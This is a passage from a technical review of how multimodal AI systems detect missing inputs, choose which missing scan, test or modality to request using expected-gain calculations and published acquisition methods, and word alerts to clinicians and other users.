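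### How far to trust a verdict of "sufficient"

The film medians give a rough idea of how informative a "sufficient" verdict is. If they described a single model judging 1,000 cases, it would give 116 "insufficient" verdicts, of which 90 would be right. Answers would change in 701 cases overall, so the other 611 changes would fall among the 884 cases it called sufficient, a rate of 69%. The rate across all cases would be 70%, so a "sufficient" verdict was almost no help in predicting whether an answer would change.

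By the same calculation, the chance of a change on the driving questions falls from 29% to 15%. That is a useful signal, but it rests on 55 questions, and one unexpected change in seven is a high rate for driving. The longer prompt needed to ask for the verdict also lowered the open models' accuracy by a median of 3.6 points, and by 18.4 points on max-flow problems with both inputs.

If a model's verdict is "insufficient", asking for the missing input is reasonable when it is easy to obtain, although such requests were often unnecessary in the dementia study. A verdict of "sufficient" should not cancel an alert about an input that the developer already knows the task requires. Before relying on the verdict for more than this, a developer can take complete past cases, withhold one input at a time, and count how often the model rated the remaining inputs sufficient but gave a different answer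 than it did with all of them.

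## Choosing which missing input to ask for, and wording the alert

Javadov and colleagues found that a model's own assessment of whether it has enough input is not very reliable, so a system needs another way to decide what to request. It has to identify which inputs are missing, estimate how much each would improve the answer, and word the request so that someone can act on it.

### From a list of inputs to a mask

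For the presence check, the developer lists the inputs that each task expects, and a program compares the list with what has arrived. For the tumour networks, the list would be T1, T1CE, T2 and FLAIR. If the contrast scan hasn't come, the program records

(1, 0, 1, 1).

The list of which scans are present is a mask, in the same format as those that modality dropout draws at random. The program should match scans by name rather than by their order in the stack. It should also check that each file opens and belongs to the right patient and examination, so that an empty or outdated file doesn't count as present.

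A network can take the mask as extra numbers. Hou and colleagues' survival network uses 0-or-1 markers this way and did worse without them. It also attaches a learned vector to each input to identify its type, and removing these vectors lowered its C-index from 0.812 to 0.775. The network therefore seems to benefit from explicit type labels as well as the markers.

A chat model can receive the same information in a sentence. The program should write that sentence from the result of the actual check, because a false attachment count alone brought back mirages in tests by Asadi and colleagues.

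### What MissRAG's prompts added

*MissRAG* (Pipoli, Saporita and colleagues, 2025) tested such sentences on three open models that accept text, sound and video. Its software adds a status line, such as "Audio: Present; Video: Missing", to the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. It then adds an instruction, which for missing video is to use the audio "to infer a probable visual context".

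The table shows the effect on one of the models, OneLLM. The first three rows give accuracy on questions about music videos. The other rows give CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Task and missing input | Default prompt | Status line only | Status line and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no audio | 48.89 | 49.68 | 51.72 |
| Questions, no video | 39.48 | 40.79 | 41.81 |
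| Questions, nothing missing | 49.86 | 51.01 | 51.32 |
| Captions, no audio | 20.41 | 23.06 | 23.79 |
| Captions, no video | 3.34 | 3.69 | 3.77 |
| Captions, nothing missing | 26.40 | 26.27 | 26.42 |

The gains are mostly small, and some of them may have little to do with the missing input. On MOSI, a set of video clips in which people give opinions, the prompts raised OneLLM's accuracy at judging sentiment by 20.1 points when audio was missing and by 19.1 points when nothing was missing. The researchers count an answer with more than one label as wrong, so a prompt that only got the model to give a single label would raise both scores.

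Across five datasets, the prompts alone improved 20 of OneLLM's 23 scores. The three that fell were all on MOSEI, a larger set of opinion clips, with two of the three inputs missing. With only text left, accuracy dropped from 58.75% to 47.69%. Putting the same words in the user's message instead of the system message gave lower scores in five of the six conditions in the table.

MissRAG can also replace the missing input with the closest match from the training data and change the status to "Prototype". When the video was missing, this raised the caption score from 3.77 to 16.57, far more than the prompts did. The new status marks the video as a substitute, but it appears only in the prompt, so a user who reads the caption may not know that it draws on a different video.

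The instruction to infer the missing content may raise a benchmark score, but it is unsuitable for an alert because it encourages the model to invent the kind of detail that makes mirages misleading. A developer could keep the status line and replace the instruction with one to name the missing input. Pipoli and colleagues did not test that version, and they scored whether answers were right, not whether they mentioned the missing input.

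### Expected gain minus cost

When several inputs are missing, the standard rule for choosing between them is to compute

net gain = expected error now − expected error with the input − cost of the input,

then request the input with the largest net gain. The system repeats the calculation after each arrival and stops when no net gain is positive.

Suppose the expected error is now 0.30, meaning that 30 of 100 such answers would be wrong. An image would cut it to 0.10 at a cost of 0.05, and a blood test would cut it to 0.22 at a cost of 0.01. The net gains are

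image: 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15

blood test: 0.30 − 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.07.

The system should ask for the image, or for the blood test if the scanner is down. Once the image has arrived, the error is 0.10. If the blood test would then cut the error only to 0.095, the gain of 0.005 is less than the test's cost, and the system should stop asking for inputs.

The subtraction works only if errors and costs share a unit. A cost of 0.05 means the hospital would accept five more wrong answers per 100 patients to avoid taking the images. Somebody has to make that judgment, and it can change which input to request. In this example, the blood test becomes the better request once the images cost more than 0.13.

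An input can be relevant to a question and still bring no net gain, because the inputs already present may be enough to answer it. Li and Gai (2026) make this distinction in *Modality Relevance is not Modality Utility* for systems that search collections of text, tables and images. They propose attempting an answer first and using the images only for selected questions.

The rule also looks only one step ahead, so it can stop too early. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict the alarm, but knowing both determines it. In *ICYM²I*, Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this problem and got AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.49 from the single inputs and 1.00 from both. A one-step rule would find a gain of about zero for each input and request neither.

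A system can avoid this by scoring sets of inputs as well as single ones. *Efficient Multimodal Inference Through Adaptive Acquisition and Sequential Fusion* (Mohapatra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, EAMA, that does this and stops when no set has a positive net value. The system then has more candidates to score, since ten missing inputs form 1,023 possible sets.

The hardest number to obtain is the expected error with an input that nobody has seen yet. Early attempts to learn when an input is worth acquiring had mixed results. Kossen et al. (2023), in *Active Acquisition for Multimodal Temporal Data*, trained agents to decide at each moment which inputs to acquire. In an artificial task, the agent learned to acquire a digit almost only when a separate counter stood at 0, and it reached 92.4% accuracy with 46.2% of the digits. But on real data, the agents did not learn to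 adapt their choices to each case.

### Which patients should get the test

A hospital may not have enough places to give everyone a costly test. *Cohort-Based Active Modality Acquisition* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 tests for 100,000 people. The aim is to choose which 1,000 people to test so that the final risk ranking of all 100,000 is as accurate as possible.

The method uses imputation to decide which patients to test, not to replace the test. For each patient, a generative model produces several plausible versions of the missing input's internal features. The classifier makes a prediction from each version, and the software ranks patients by the average difference between these predictions and the current one.

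A hypothetical example with two patients shows why this can work better than testing whoever has the most uncertain prediction. Both patients have a current risk of 0.5. For the first, the imputed results lead to risks of 0.9 and 0.1, so the real test would probably settle whether the risk is high or low. For the second, every imputed result leaves the risk near 0.5, so the test would be wasted. The spread of these risks indicates how much a real test might change the prediction.

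Rheude and colleagues score each method of choosing whom to test by the share of the full improvement it captures, averaged over budgets from testing nobody to testing everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the results are on average as good as testing everyone. The table gives this score for AUROC. For the UK Biobank, the task was to predict the onset of lupus, and the costly input was a panel of blood proteins. Symile is a hospital dataset with ten prediction tasks, which the table averages.

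| Who gets the input first | UK Biobank | Symile | MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected change in prediction | 0.641 | 0.833 | 0.855 |
| Most uncertain prediction now | 0.365 | 0.480 | 0.525 |
| Random choice | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.490 |
| Largest actual change (needs the real input) | 0.978 | 0.883 | 0.882 |

In the UK Biobank, choosing the people whose predictions were most uncertain worked worse than choosing at random. Choosing by expected change in prediction did best among the usable methods on all three AUROC averages. But when the researchers scored the lupus task by AUPRC, which gives more weight to finding the rare positive cases, ranking people by expected risk scored 0.713 and ranking by expected change scored 0.658.

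A large change is also not always an improvement. Rheude and colleagues left out data splits in which the extra input made the model worse, so their averages don't reflect those cases. Their strongest benchmark, an oracle with access to the correct labels, scored 1.141 in the UK Biobank. It did better than testing everyone because it left some people untested, presumably those for whom the new input would have misled the model.

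The method handles a single input, which the hospital selects in advance and which costs the same for every patient. A hospital can therefore use it to decide which patients to contact about the blood panel, but not whether a particular patient needs the panel or an MRI scan. The researchers also created the gaps in the data themselves, except in the UK Biobank.

### Which input to use next, and when to stop

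Mohapatra and colleagues' system, SEMARC, chooses inputs separately for each case. It starts with the input that contributes most on average, makes a prediction, and then either picks another input or stops. The researchers first train the predictor on random subsets of inputs in random orders, so that it can make a prediction at every stage.

A table compiled from past cases gives the first estimate of each input's value. For every set of inputs already used and every true class, the table lists the average increase in correct answers from adding each remaining input. SEMARC weights those increases by its current class probabilities and subtracts each input's cost.

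Suppose it is judging emotion from a transcript and gives "angry" a probability of 0.7 and "sad" 0.3. In past cases, adding audio raised accuracy by 0.02 for angry speakers and by 0.20 for sad ones. The expected gain is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074.

If the penalty for using audio is 0.05, SEMARC should use it. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the expected gain would be 0.029, so SEMARC should stop. A small network then corrects these first estimates. It learns from rewards for correct final answers minus the penalties for the inputs, so it can account for later steps that the table misses.

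The researchers tested SEMARC on six datasets of emotions, gestures and other activities. It used about 48% of the available inputs on average. Compared with the most accurate rival on each dataset, its F1 was 3.2% higher on average and its computation 61.4% lower. On IEMOCAP, an emotion dataset, removing the option to stop raised the share of inputs used from 65% to 100% but left F1 at about 0.67, so the extra inputs brought almost no benefit. When Mohapatra and colleagues used EAMA's selection method with the same predictor, F1 averaged 0.74 across the six datasets, compared with 0.77 for SEMARC's own method, though EAMA was somewhat faster.

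SEMARC also works when its first choice of input is unavailable, for example because a scanner is broken. When the researchers removed that input, it chose another and still left roughly 35 to 55% of the remaining inputs unused. With 10 to 40% of inputs missing at random, it matched or beat the best competing method in 21 of 24 conditions.

But SEMARC chooses only among inputs that have already arrived, to save computing time and energy, and never asks a person for anything. Its table could in principle score a missing input too, because the calculation depends only on the current probabilities and the set of inputs already used. The researchers did not test this use, which could involve a different kind of burden, such as a patient's time in a scanner rather than a few milliseconds of computing on a phone.

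### Learning from a teacher with hindsight

Past cases with complete records offer a more direct training signal, because software can reveal each hidden test and check which one would have helped most. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) build a teacher that does this. Their main dataset covers patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the inputs to choose from are panels of clinical, genetic and tissue data.

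The teacher scores each missing test by the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Suppose that a patient has type A of two tumour types. With the tissue slide, the model would give type A a probability of 0.9, and with the genetic test 0.6. The scores are

tissue slide: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

genetic test: (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32.

Lower is better, so the teacher ranks the slide first. A second network, the student, receives only the tests already done and the mask, and learns to reproduce the teacher's ranking. Its training hides random sets of tests, much as modality dropout does. The hospital would use only the student, because the teacher needs the diagnosis and the test results in advance.

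On the glioma data, the student achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for under a quarter of the cost of all the tests. Its accuracy averaged 81.0% across budgets. This fell to 80.0% when the teacher was given the test results but not the diagnosis, and to 76.7% when the teacher ranked tests at random. Most of the improvement over random ranking therefore came from giving the teacher the test results.

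Meng and colleagues estimate that even the best possible student could match the teacher's first choice in only 30 to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset. Two patients may look the same before testing but turn out to need different tests, so a mismatch with the teacher is not necessarily a bad decision. An alert should therefore present the test it requests as the best choice given the current record, not as the one test that will settle the diagnosis.

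The student is less suited to deciding whether to ask at all, because it has no option to stop and keeps choosing tests until the remaining budget can't cover another. The researchers reason that each patient has a separate budget, so unspent money would not help anyone else. People who have to supply the inputs might disagree. The teacher also ranks the tests without accounting for cost. In the earlier worked example, it would rank the image above the blood test even if the image cost 0.15, which would give the blood test the larger net gain.

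### When past cases give the wrong value

All these methods estimate an input's usefulness from cases that have it, and those cases may be unusual. Choi and colleagues argue that this can make an input look more or less useful than it would be if every case had it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, half have a certain symptom. Only patients with both the symptom and a positive scan have the disease, and half of all scans are positive. Doctors scan 40 of the 50 patients with the symptom and 10 of the 50 without it. The scan is unnecessary for patients without the symptom, but a guess without the scan is wrong half the time for patients who have the symptom.

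Scanning all 100 patients would prevent 25 errors, a gain of 0.25 per patient. Among the 50 who had a scan, it prevents 20 errors, a gain of 0.40 per patient. If a scan must prevent 0.30 errors per patient to be worthwhile, the gain estimated from the records is 0.10 above that threshold, but the true gain from scanning everyone is 0.05 below it. The records can also understate the gain. If the symptom alone were enough to establish the disease and the scan mattered only for patients without the symptom, the records would show a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.25.

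Choi and colleagues correct for this with inverse probability weighting, which gives each complete case the weight

weight = 1 / probability that such a case is complete.

Each scanned patient with the symptom counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each one without it counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5. The 20 prevented errors become 20 × 1.25 = 25, and the total becomes 40 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 100 patients, so the gain is 25 / 100 = 0.25, the correct value. The researchers apply the weights when they train the model and when they test it, because weighting only one of these steps can leave a bias.

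A system that considered the symptom before requesting the scan would avoid the mistake in this example, because the scan is as valuable within each group in the records as it is in reality. The danger is greatest when a developer uses an average to decide that every patient should have the input.

Choi and colleagues studied 98,397 adults who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound, only 12.8% of whom also had a chest X-ray. They asked whether the X-ray would add to the ECG in detecting structural heart disease. Information found only in the X-ray made up about 5% of the total from the two inputs without the correction, and 1.8% with it. They conclude that the X-ray is not independently useful for this diagnosis.

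The change in percentage overstates how much the correction altered the X-ray's value. The X-ray's unique information was 0.01 before and after the correction, to two decimal places. Its share fell because the estimate of information common to both inputs rose from 0.10 to 0.48. That rise is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. A disease that affects 20.6% of patients carries about 0.73 bits of uncertainty, and if the estimates are in bits, the corrected total of 0.57 would remove more than three quarters of it. An AUROC of 0.83 suggests the two inputs together are much less informative than that. Simpler evidence still supports the conclusion, since the corrected AUROC was 0.82 with the ECG alone and 0.83 with both.

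The weights are right only if the recorded data explain why inputs are missing. If a doctor orders an X-ray because a patient looks unwell and nobody records that impression, the weights can't correct for it. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of getting the input. When that chance is one in a thousand, each patient who gets it counts as a thousand, and the estimate becomes very unstable.

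### What the alert should contain

A complete alert has to cover more than the name of the missing input. The following illustration, which does not come from an existing product, uses the brain tumour case:

> **The contrast-enhanced T1 scan is missing.** We have the T1, T2 and FLAIR scans from 6 October. Without the contrast scan, we cannot outline the enhancing tumour or measure its volume. A provisional outline of the whole tumour is ready for review. Please send the contrast-enhanced scan from the same examination. If the patient cannot have the injection, select "Not possible". Meanwhile, the enhancing-tumour field will stay blank and the case will stay open.

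The presence check can supply the alert's first two sentences. The next two, about what the system can and cannot answer, require testing each output with and without each input, as Öchsner and colleagues did for FLAIR. Acquisition methods don't produce this information, because they rank inputs by their effect on an overall score. The developer has to store the test results beside the list of expected inputs.

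When several inputs are missing, an acquisition rule can choose which to request if someone has set the costs. The system can skip that calculation and request an input directly if the task is known to require it. The message should also allow for the request being wrong. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about business figures and asks for missing details one at a time. Its designers accept that an irrelevant question uses up a turn, but the user can recover by supplying a different detail. The "Not possible" option in the sample alert serves a similar purpose.

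Designers have to decide what the system does while it waits for the missing input. Leaving the volume field blank matters because a zero would look like a measured volume. Hou and colleagues would send high-stakes cases, such as surgical planning, to their still untested diffusion model even when uncertainty is low. In a car, the alert may have to be a request for the driver to take over. A chat model that refuses to answer at least doesn't make one up, but a refusal alone doesn't give the user a next step.

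Evidence from users is scarce. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people who used Be My AI, an app that answers questions about their photos. In the participants' diaries, additional photos resolved 10.44% of the cases that the app could not answer at first. So people do sometimes supply what is missing, but in these cases the app already had one photo, and taking another takes little effort. The acquisition studies simulate a request by revealing data that the researchers already hold. They do not measure whether a doctor would understand the alert, send the right scan, or start ignoring alerts after too many unnecessary ones.
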